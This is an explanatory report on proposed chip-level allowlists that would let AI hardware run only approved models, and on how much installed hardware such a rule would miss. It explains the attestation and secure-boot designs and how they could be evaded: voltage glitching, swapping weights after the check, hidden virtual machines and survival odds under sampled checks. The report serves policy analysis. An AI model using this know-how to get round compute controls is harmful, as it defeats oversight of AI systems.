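# AI hardware that a chip-level model allowlist would not reach: graphics cards, phones, laptops and accelerators already installed

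## What a chip-level allowlist needs from the hardware it governs

A chip-level model allowlist is a proposed rule under which AI chips would run only models that an authority has approved. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. Anyone with the file and a suitable chip can run the model, which engineers call inference. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, so they can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, retrain it to weaken its safeguards and run it on a machine nobody monitors, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

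The proposal therefore relies on hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share worldwide, whereas chips are physical objects, and the best ones come from a few firms, including Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacture. If those firms built chips that checked a model before running it, an unapproved file could still circulate but be useless to many of the people who had it. The number would depend on how much hardware lacked the check.

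### Who has proposed it

The idea of a chip-level allowlist grew out of a broader proposal in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). The memo describes a tamper-proof processor placed beside each AI chip, carrying rules that several governments could agree on and later change. Most of its example rules concern training, such as caps on the computation or data that go into a new model, but one would require developers to encrypt finished weights so that only approved devices could use them. That rule protects weights a company has kept secret but does little about open-weight models. Their weights are already in circulation unencrypted, so the chip itself has to block the files.

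An appendix to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an allowlist. It describes chips that would need a current licence for general work but could always run a short set of permitted tasks. Authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, for example inference on a named model with named safeguards, and the chip would run those even without a licence. If the authorities signed most popular models, most inference chips could operate permanently on the permitted tasks alone. The fallback is meant to protect owners, and the report compares it to a bill of rights, but it would restrict an unlicensed chip in the same way as an allowlist. The report also warns that an approval nobody can withdraw is risky, because a model's potential for misuse may only become clear long after release, and that a state able to sign workloads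 itself could undermine an international rule.

The most direct proposal for a chip-level allowlist is a 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does much of the world's AI work, and under this proposal it would not load a model without a safety certificate. The post compares these certificates to the ones web browsers check, but acknowledges that while an issuer can verify that a website encrypts its traffic, nobody yet has a reliable way to establish that a model is safe. As a fallback, it proposes certifying only that the weights are the ones a laboratory originally released. That would block versions retrained for harm along with every harmless version made by a researcher or hobbyist, so the post suggests applying the rule only to models above some level of capability. That threshold would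 be hard for a chip to apply, because it can easily measure the size of an unfamiliar file but not what the model can do.

No government or chipmaker appears to enforce such an allowlist today. The parts needed for one exist separately, mostly as research designs, and they show what the hardware would have to do.

### From a signed list to a signed report

The authority first computes a hash of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Chips carrying the matching public key can then check an entry without contacting anyone. Withdrawing an approval is harder, because a chip that never receives a new list will go on accepting the old one. To address this problem for their own rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarding processor block the chip unless its owner regularly installs new firmware (the low-level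 software stored on a device), perhaps every three months.

When someone loads a model, the chip has to compute the same fingerprint from the data it receives, which security engineers call a measurement. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a scheme which doesn't fix the order of the values, or checks too early in the loading process, could let two quite different models share a fingerprint without anyone breaking the hash function. Quantisation adds a further difficulty because it stores weights in fewer bits so that a model fits in less memory, and each quantised version is a different file with a different hash. Either the authority approves every version separately, or the chip checks the original and then relies on the conversion software.

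A model's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for AI accelerators (chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic), measures the weights, the description of the model's layers and the small programs that carry out each operation. It measures all three because an attacker may control the host computer that runs the driver, the software that feeds work to the chip, and could then reorder the tasks or point the chip to a different program.

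A large model's weights sit in separate memory and stream into the chip as it works, so someone with access to that memory could also pass the check with one model and then swap in another. *SILK* (2026) addresses this with a guard circuit between the memory and the accelerator. The circuit authenticates weights as they stream in, holds the output on the chip until the weights used to produce it have passed, and discards the output if they fail.

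The hardware must then decide whether to run the model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that does this on small devices, built for the commercial purpose of stopping resellers from replacing the language model a manufacturer installed. The manufacturer hides a watermark in the intermediate values that each layer of its model produces. While the model runs, a protected area of the processor picks a few layers at random and checks them for the watermark. If the watermark matches in full, the model continues running; otherwise, the device is forced to reset.

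Sampling keeps the cost down and makes the odds of evasion calculable. If a model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each round samples k, the chance of surviving r rounds is

(C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a model of 32 layers with one altered and four sampled per round. The attacker survives a single round with probability 28/32, or 87.5%, and twenty rounds with probability of about 7%. At one check every 50 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), twenty rounds is a thousand tokens. If the attacker has replaced every layer, the formula gives no chance of surviving even one round.

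Zhang and colleagues tested the system on models of 1 billion to 15 billion parameters, a respectable range for a phone or laptop. But their security argument assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, which may be fair when the adversary is a reseller. Under an allowlist, the adversary is often the owner, who may be able to replace the operating system.

The last step is remote attestation, in which the device sends a remote verifier a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running. A chip could reliably refuse unapproved models without sending these reports, but a regulator could not tell it from a chip whose owner had removed the check. Attestation depends on a root of trust, the key and code fixed in the chip at manufacture. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for small accelerators, the manufacturer gives each device its own pair of keys, burns the private key into fuses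 that only a secure part of the chip can read, and puts the public key in a certificate. The verifier traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and sends a fresh random number with each request so that the device cannot replay an old report. This assumes that the manufacturer is honest and careful because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who can obtain or certify such keys could produce valid reports without a chip.

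*Tessera* uses its keys to tie a vendor's encrypted weights to one device, so the model can't run on other chips. This differs from an allowlist, which has to stop a chip from running unapproved models. A device can protect a vendor's weights very well without restricting which other models it runs.

### Three tests of coverage

An allowlist binds a device only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

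- **Root of trust.** Does the device have a key and start-up code, fixed at manufacture, that its owner cannot change?
- **Weight coverage.** Does its attestation cover the model's weights, and not just its firmware and programs?
- **Refusal.** Does it block weights that are not on the list?

Anything else that can run a model is uncovered hardware, but the reasons for failing differ and so do the prospects for repair.

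A device with no root of trust is the hardest case, because its owner could remove any model check the maker put in the driver and no remote verifier could tell. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. With rollback protection, it also rejects older versions, so an owner cannot go back to one from before the rule. Neither protection is absolute. An attacker with physical access can disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, which lets unsigned firmware through if the chip has no defences against this.

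The forum post proposes putting its check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for its GPUs, because CUDA is closed-source and new GPUs tend to need recent versions of it. This could be quick to deploy, but it would work only as long as something beneath CUDA stopped the owner from running an altered copy. The post also acknowledges that clusters of older GPUs could still run new models, though less efficiently.

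Other devices have a root of trust but do not check model weights. One reply to the post cites Apple's chips as an example to follow because they can block software that Apple has not signed. But weights are data, so an approved app can open an unapproved weights file, much as an approved photo viewer can open any photograph. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has its own key and can attest to its firmware, but that alone does not identify the model it is running. *MGX* (2020) describes an accelerator design that would meet the requirement, because its attestation lets a remote user check the hashes of both the network's definition and its weights.

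A device that can attest to the weights it runs can also run any other model. Petrie and Aarne write that protected software can prove which model it ran but does not prevent the operator from using different software on the same machine. Gloria Z makes the same point about virtual machines, the separate software computers that one server can host. An auditor could verify one virtual machine while the operator starts a second with another model. She roughly estimates that hiding 1% of the capacity of a 10,000-GPU data centre would be enough, in about 100 days, to reach the strict limit on training computation in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

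Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that stops the chip unless it receives regular authorisation, with each renewal depending on evidence that past use followed the rules. If that evidence were complete, an owner could run an unapproved model for at most one licence period before the chip stopped. The hidden virtual machine makes it doubtful that the evidence would be complete.

Manufacturers might be able to use signed firmware to add the missing functions to hardware people already own, but only if the chip has a root of trust. A root of trust relies on a secret put into the chip during manufacturing, which a download can't add later.

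### Counting devices and counting computing power

The size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. Data-centre chips differ too much in strength for a plain count to say much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by a research institute that tracks AI trends, the conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak)

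The peak is for "dense" arithmetic, so it excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. For the H100 it is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an engineering reference. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Chips slower than the H100 each count as less than one H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, or roughly 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

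Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it rests on specifications on paper. Its largest omission here is memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and reads it about 43% faster. That reading speed, called memory bandwidth, usually limits how quickly a single user gets text. The difference also appears in the totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

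H100e totals also omit some hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, but that figure covers only dedicated accelerators from five designers, not gaming cards, laptops or phones. A count of devices includes too much, because most chips could never run a language model. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, fewer than three in a million.

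An allowlist can miss a much larger share of devices than of computing power. Suppose it applies to 1,000 H100s but not to 10,000 laptops, each with a small AI accelerator capable of 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.02 H100e. It then misses 91% of the devices and 17% of the computing power. The first figure helps in estimating how many people could run an unapproved model that fits on a laptop, and the second in estimating how much work unapproved models could do in total. The second figure still overstates the laptops' capacity, because machines spread across 10,000 homes can't work together as effectively as chips in a data centre.

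Petrie and colleagues accept a gap of this kind. They expect hardware guarantees to govern only the most computing-intensive frontier AI, consider restrictions on small-scale computing largely futile, and leave it to intelligence agencies to find anyone stockpiling unguarded chips or consumer GPUs. This concession is reasonable if serious harm requires a large cluster, but much less so if a dangerous model fits on one gaming card. Whether it fits depends mainly on memory, which H100e does not measure.

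## Which hardware can run a language model, and how well

Almost any computer can run some language model, so "inference-capable" is meaningful only for a particular model and use. A device is inference-capable if it has enough memory to hold the model's weights and the conversation, and can produce text fast enough for that use. Both conditions can mostly be checked with simple arithmetic.

### Memory and speed

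The room a model takes up is

memory needed = (number of parameters × bytes per weight) + working memory

A 32-billion-parameter model has 32 billion weights, which developers usually publish at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. The weights therefore take up 64 gigabytes (GB), twice what the largest gaming card holds. Quantisation can shrink them enough to fit. In a typical scheme, software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. Each weight then takes only 4 bits, which reduces the total to 16 GB. Real files are somewhat larger, because the scales take up space and the software often keeps the more sensitive layers at higher precision. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts the 4-bit weights of this 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model at about 17 GB, or five bits per weight.

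The rounding reduces quality somewhat, though perhaps not much at 4 bits. Meta reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it released in August 2026, according to AI Central's *Agents Leave the Cloud*. An average can hide larger losses on particular tasks. Quantisation cuts the model from over 55 GB to under 20 GB.

Speed depends on a different number. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight it uses. For a single user this gives a ceiling:

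tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The chip's arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Three cases show how the two formulas work together.

| Model and device | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, gaming card with 24 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 62 tokens/s |
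| 4 billion parameters, phone | 2 GB | 2 GB | 50 GB/s (assumed) | 25 tokens/s |
| 36 billion parameters, 3 billion used per token, desktop PC | 18 GB | 1.5 GB | 83 GB/s | 55 tokens/s |

People read at perhaps five or six tokens per second, so all three are comfortable for conversation.

Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards both have 24 GB of memory and read it at close to 1,000 GB a second. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB and reads 1,800 GB a second, which would allow at most about 106 tokens per second with Qwen 3.8 27B. Actual speeds fall below such limits, often because of software. Tom's Hardware got 20 tokens per second from one popular program and almost three times as many from another. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a study of models from 1 billion to 80 billion parameters on consumer machines, found that the RTX 4090 began its answers more than 2.2 times sooner than the RTX 5090, and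 suggests that software was not yet as well adapted to the newer card. Owners of such cards can therefore expect free software updates to make them faster.

Software can get around the ceiling through speculative decoding, in which a small "drafter" model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens. Muse Glimmer comes with a drafter that makes it 3.1 times as fast on an RTX 5090, at 233 tokens per second. Without the drafter, the speed would be about 75, which is consistent with the formula's ceiling of about 90 for a 20 GB model.

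The phone's bandwidth is an assumed figure, and its other apps need memory too. A 4-billion-parameter model leaves them plenty of room on most recent phones, and a larger one might still fit. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a 4-bit version of that model can run on a smartphone. At five bits per weight, the model would need about 6 GB and produce at most 8 tokens per second on the assumed phone, which is slow but readable.

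A desktop PC with no graphics card can run a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B has 36 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so the computer must store all of them but reads only about a twelfth per token. This suits ordinary desktop memory, which is cheap and roomy but slow. The PC that Tom's Hardware used for its tests has 64 GB of memory that makes 5.2 billion transfers a second, with 8 bytes per transfer on each of two channels, or 83 GB a second. A conventional 32-billion-parameter model would generate five tokens per second on that PC, compared with 55 for the mixture-of-experts model.

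Computers with more and faster shared memory can run much larger models. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which tested local models on seven kinds of hardware, ran models of around 9 billion parameters on a $999 Mac Mini and a $599 graphics card. Machines costing $1,999 or more could run Qwen3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters.

It is hard to separate hardware that can run a model from hardware that cannot, because a device with too little memory to hold the model may still run it slowly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes software that runs a 1,500 GB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. That memory holds less than 2% of the weights, and the rest has to be read from slower storage. If such a model needed 20 GB per token from a drive that supplies 7 GB a second, each token would take about three seconds. That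 is too slow for conversation, but it would still produce nearly 30,000 tokens a day. A count of inference-capable devices therefore has to specify both a model and a minimum speed, and the right minimum is lower for users who can wait.

### Why many users and long tasks change the limits

A company that serves thousands of people doesn't read the weights afresh for each of them. It groups their requests into a batch, reads each weight once and applies it to every conversation in the batch. The reading takes the same time as before, but the arithmetic grows with each conversation, because every weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. At some batch size the arithmetic takes as long as the reading:

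batch size = (operations per second × bytes per weight) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. With 8-bit weights, its speed is limited mainly by memory bandwidth until it serves roughly 295 conversations at once, and mainly by arithmetic beyond that. H100-equivalents, which compare chips by arithmetic speed, are therefore a much better measure of a busy data centre than of a gaming card with one user.

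The calculation leaves out working memory, and for long tasks that is a serious omission. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for each token so far. Engineers call this store the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), and its size is

cache = 2 × layers × values per layer × bytes per value × tokens

In a common design with 64 layers, each token adds a key and a value to the cache in every layer. Each holds 1,024 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so a token adds about 262 kilobytes in total. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes 8.4 GB, slightly more than the 8 GB left on the 24 GB card after loading a 16 GB model. The chip also has to read the cache along with the weights, so by the end of such a conversation the maximum speed would fall from 62 to about 41 tokens per second.

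Memory also limits how many conversations a chip can process at once. An H100 with 80 GB of memory that holds a 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits has 48 GB left, enough for about 183,000 tokens of cache. Split among 295 conversations, that gives each about 620 tokens, slightly more than a page of text. With longer conversations, the chip runs out of memory before it uses all its computing capacity, and a gaming card runs out much sooner.

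Agents, models that work through a task by running programs and reading the results, have the longest conversations because every document, error message and earlier step stays in the record. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports 9.87 billion tokens read and 128 million written over the company's suite of mostly agent-like tests. That is about 77 tokens read for every one written, presumably in large part because the agent resubmits the growing record at each step.

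On 24 GB cards, Tom's Hardware could fit about 112,000 tokens of conversation beside Qwen 3.8 27B, and only by quantising the cache to 8 bits and keeping everything else off the card. The model accepts 262,000. Those 112,000 tokens shared the remaining 7 GB, or about 62 kilobytes each. That is less than half of what the common design would use at the same precision, so model designers are evidently also reducing the memory each token needs.

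Reading a long prompt strains a device in another way. The chip can process many prompt tokens in one pass, as it does with a batch, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. The desktop without a graphics card is slow at this. If its processor managed 1 trillion useful operations a second, it would need over three minutes to read a 32,000-token prompt, even with only 3 billion parameters in use. A good gaming card could do the same in a few seconds.

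Agents can therefore run on home hardware, but slowly. Artificial Analysis gives an average of 28.8 minutes per task for Qwen 3.8 27B on cloud servers that produce 64 tokens per second. Generating the tokens alone would take about an hour and a half at the 20 tokens per second that one program achieved on an RTX 5090. It would take almost four days on the computer that reads the model's weights from a drive and needs three seconds per token.

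### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

Whether any of this matters for an allowlist depends on how capable the models are that fit. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far they trail the frontier, meaning the strongest models of any kind. They compared open-weight models small enough for one consumer graphics card with the leading closed models of the time, and asked how long after a frontier model reached a given score a small model matched it. They used four measures:

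- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam
- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks
- LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers

The lag was 6 to 12 months. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 less than eight months later. The estimate depends on quantisation reducing performance only slightly, because a 30-billion-parameter model does not fit on any of these cards at 16 bits.

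Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) drew a policy lesson from the finding: new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Every model behind that estimate is now out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the study for models of this size, but results from 2026 allow rough updates, which don't agree very well.

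The longest lag comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The hosted version of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Epoch AI's record of frontier scores lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 in March 2025, eleven months earlier. But the Qwen score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, which extends from below the score of o1, from December 2024, to above that of GPT-5, from August 2025. The true lag could therefore be anything from under seven months to over fourteen.

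In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* reported that Qwen3.5 27B had scored 42 on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. The comparison slightly favors the smaller model, since GPT-5 can also run at high effort. The best closed models had reached 57 by April.

Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, narrowed the gap again. It scored 52 on a later version of the index, which surprised Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. That put it one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, after 3.4 months. Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card, came close to GPT-5.4's score in five or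 six months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 in June.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. So requiring a model to fit on one gaming card seems to add two to seven months to the lag, depending on the index. A total lag of six months to a year still looks about right for benchmark scores.

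These figures all date when a small model reached a level that the frontier had reached earlier, so they don't show how long small models will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind are open models?* raises the same ambiguity about comparisons of open and closed models. If an open model catches up after four months, it is unclear whether that was the lag at the start of the four months or at the end. The analysis also describes a bias that could make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one if benchmark organisations test more of them.

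Forecasts of what this hardware can run have become outdated quickly. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run something as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he considered this conservative. By August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B was within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, though that doesn't show that the two are equally good at real work.

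### Do benchmarks overstate small models?

Epoch AI warned that the lag it estimated in 2025 may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Muse Glimmer seems to be an example. In Meta's own tests, it beat two rivals of similar size at using software tools, but AI Central reports a less favourable independent result from Artificial Analysis.

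The clearest weakness is factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. GPT-5 scored −10 on it at medium effort. Qwen3.5 27B, which had tied with GPT-5 on the overall index, scored −42, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis says that knowledge recall improves with size and that small models cannot close the gap by reasoning for longer. A model stores facts in its weights, and a small model has fewer of them. Buntz ran into this problem with his first question to Qwen3.5-9B. He asked the model what it was, and it wrongly answered that Google had trained it.

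Small models also take longer to complete tasks than their scores suggest. Qwen 3.8 27B takes nearly twice as long per task as the median for comparable models because it writes so much while reasoning.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models could correctly handle 88.7% of the chat and reasoning queries it tested. This is good evidence that people could do without the cloud for most purposes. But most everyday questions are easy, so the figure is weak evidence about whether local models can do the difficult tasks that an allowlist would exist to prevent.

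Weak factual recall matters less when a user gives the model documents or a search tool, because the model then has to use facts rather than remember them. Small models have improved most at this kind of work. On Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55, against 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. But the added text makes the conversation longer, and a gaming card has limited memory for it. The benchmarks probably do overstate small models, especially for work that depends on recalling obscure facts without help. The practical lag is therefore likely longer than six months, though nothing here suggests that it is many years.

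### Better models for the same device

The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters, so models of the same size from different years show how much better the models that run on the same device have become. Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters, came out in March 2025 and scores 10 on the version of the Intelligence Index on which Qwen3.5 27B scores 42. On a later version of the index, Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 and its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52, according to a comment in the forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. All of these models fit on the same 24 GB card once quantised. Tom's Hardware ran Qwen3.8 27B on an RTX 3090, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

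The index has since changed again, and Qwen 3.8 27B now scores only 20 because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones. For comparisons over time the company has a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed so that models released years apart share one scale. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed these scores, among others:

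| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (highest effort) | 27 billion | 303 |
| Muse Glimmer (high effort) | 30 billion | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 36 billion, 3 billion used per token | 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 254 |

K2 Horizon 7B now outscores Gemma 4 31B, which was among the best models for a gaming card in April. At five bits per weight, K2 Horizon 7B takes up about 4.4 GB and Gemma 4 31B about 19 GB, so some laptops that could not run Gemma 4 31B can run the higher-scoring model.

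Phones seem to be following, with a longer delay. Tunguz, an investor, claims that Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months later. His comparison rests on one coding test, so it is little evidence that the two models match on other tasks.

New devices will also have more memory. *Intelligence per Watt* finds that the memory of consumer accelerators grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. But the difficulty for an allowlist comes from improvement in models of a fixed size. An authority might exempt every device with less than 24 GB of memory on the grounds that no dangerous model fits. That judgement would be based on one year's models, and the exempt devices could still run later, more capable models of the same size.

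## Data-centre accelerators already installed

An allowlist looks more practical for data-centre accelerators than for most other hardware, because a few firms design them and large companies own most of them. By mid-2026, chipmakers had delivered accelerators equivalent to roughly 32 million H100s. Many of these chips can prove remotely which firmware they are running, but none is known to block unapproved models.

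### The size of the stock

Most makers don't publish how many accelerators they sell, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100e. In April, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Google's holdings at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Three more months of sales probably explain most of the increase. The Nvidia revenue data behind Epoch AI's database originally ran only to October 2025, and the shipments that Voronoi's *Ranked* lists for the last three months of the year add up to 4.5 million H100e.

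The total for mid-2026 has to be estimated. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, quarterly sales would rise from 4.5 million in late 2025 to 5.7 million and then 7.1 million, bringing the total to about 33 million by the end of June. A second estimate starts from mid-2025, when the same growth rate implies a stock of about 12 million. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing power grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which gives 31 million. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on the same total for the end of 2025.

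The stock has kept growing since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. If the whole industry kept growing at its earlier rate, the stock passed 40 million H100e by the end of September.

These figures cover chips that makers have delivered, often to a company that assembles servers. A chip may then take weeks or months to begin running in a data centre. If that lag were three months, about 15.5 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025.

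### How the estimates work

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from data-centre computing products that the company reports every quarter. It divides this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides by price:

number of chips = (computing revenue × share earned by that chip) ÷ average price

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia's computing revenue was $38.9 billion. If H100s accounted for 80% of that and sold for about $30,700 each, Nvidia sold about a million of them. The assumed price is uncertain. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include part of the cost of the surrounding server.

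Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper estimate is close, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips lower than Nvidia's figure. By Nvidia's published specifications, each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the missing chips would add more than a million H100e, about as much as all the AI chips Amazon had designed and installed for itself by then.

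Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and a margin of around 60% puts the price at about $12,000. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values, which gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e for TPUs at the end of 2025.

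Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators, largely by studying satellite images of two data-centre sites and guessing what share of the fleet they held. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was almost twice the announced figure, though the difference of about 0.7 million H100e was less than 4% of the world total.

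Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database span about a factor of two. The world total is probably more accurate, because it depends mainly on Nvidia, for which the evidence is best. But a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect many quarters in the same direction, so it would not average out.

Besides gaming cards, the total leaves out chips for self-driving cars, Nvidia's lower-grade L40 data-centre card, the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and chips from various smaller makers. The record starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which makes the total too high. This probably matters little for now because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

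### Chips by maker and generation

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million accelerators had shipped by late 2025. Their combined computing power equalled that of roughly 20 million H100s, so the average accelerator was about as fast as an H100. Nvidia made about half of the chips, and these provided over 66% of the computing power.

The table extends the breakdown to mid-2026. The Blackwell share is Epoch AI's own figure, and the other rows are estimates based on its earlier counts and on quarterly shipments.

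| Chips | H100e, mid-2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 16 million | 50% |
| Google TPU, all versions | 6 million | 19% |
| Nvidia Hopper, including versions for China | 5 million | 16% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.5 million | 5% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.5 million | 5% |
| Huawei and other Chinese makers | 1 million | 3% |
| Nvidia A100 and its version for China | 0.4 million | 1% |

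The Hopper row is Epoch AI's count for October 2025 plus a small allowance for the Chinese versions and later sales. The TPU row is the 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 plus about a million for each of the next two quarters. The estimates for Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers are much rougher and could easily be off by half. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is missing because the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter that ended in July 2026.

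Nvidia's A100s, launched in 2020, provide only a small share of the world's computing power, but they could still run unapproved models. Nvidia's entire computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough for at most about a million A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 each. The total in use may be somewhat higher, but each A100 has only about a third of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB of memory, as much as an H100, so it can hold the same models. Someone who wanted to run one unapproved model for a small group of users would lose little by choosing an A100.

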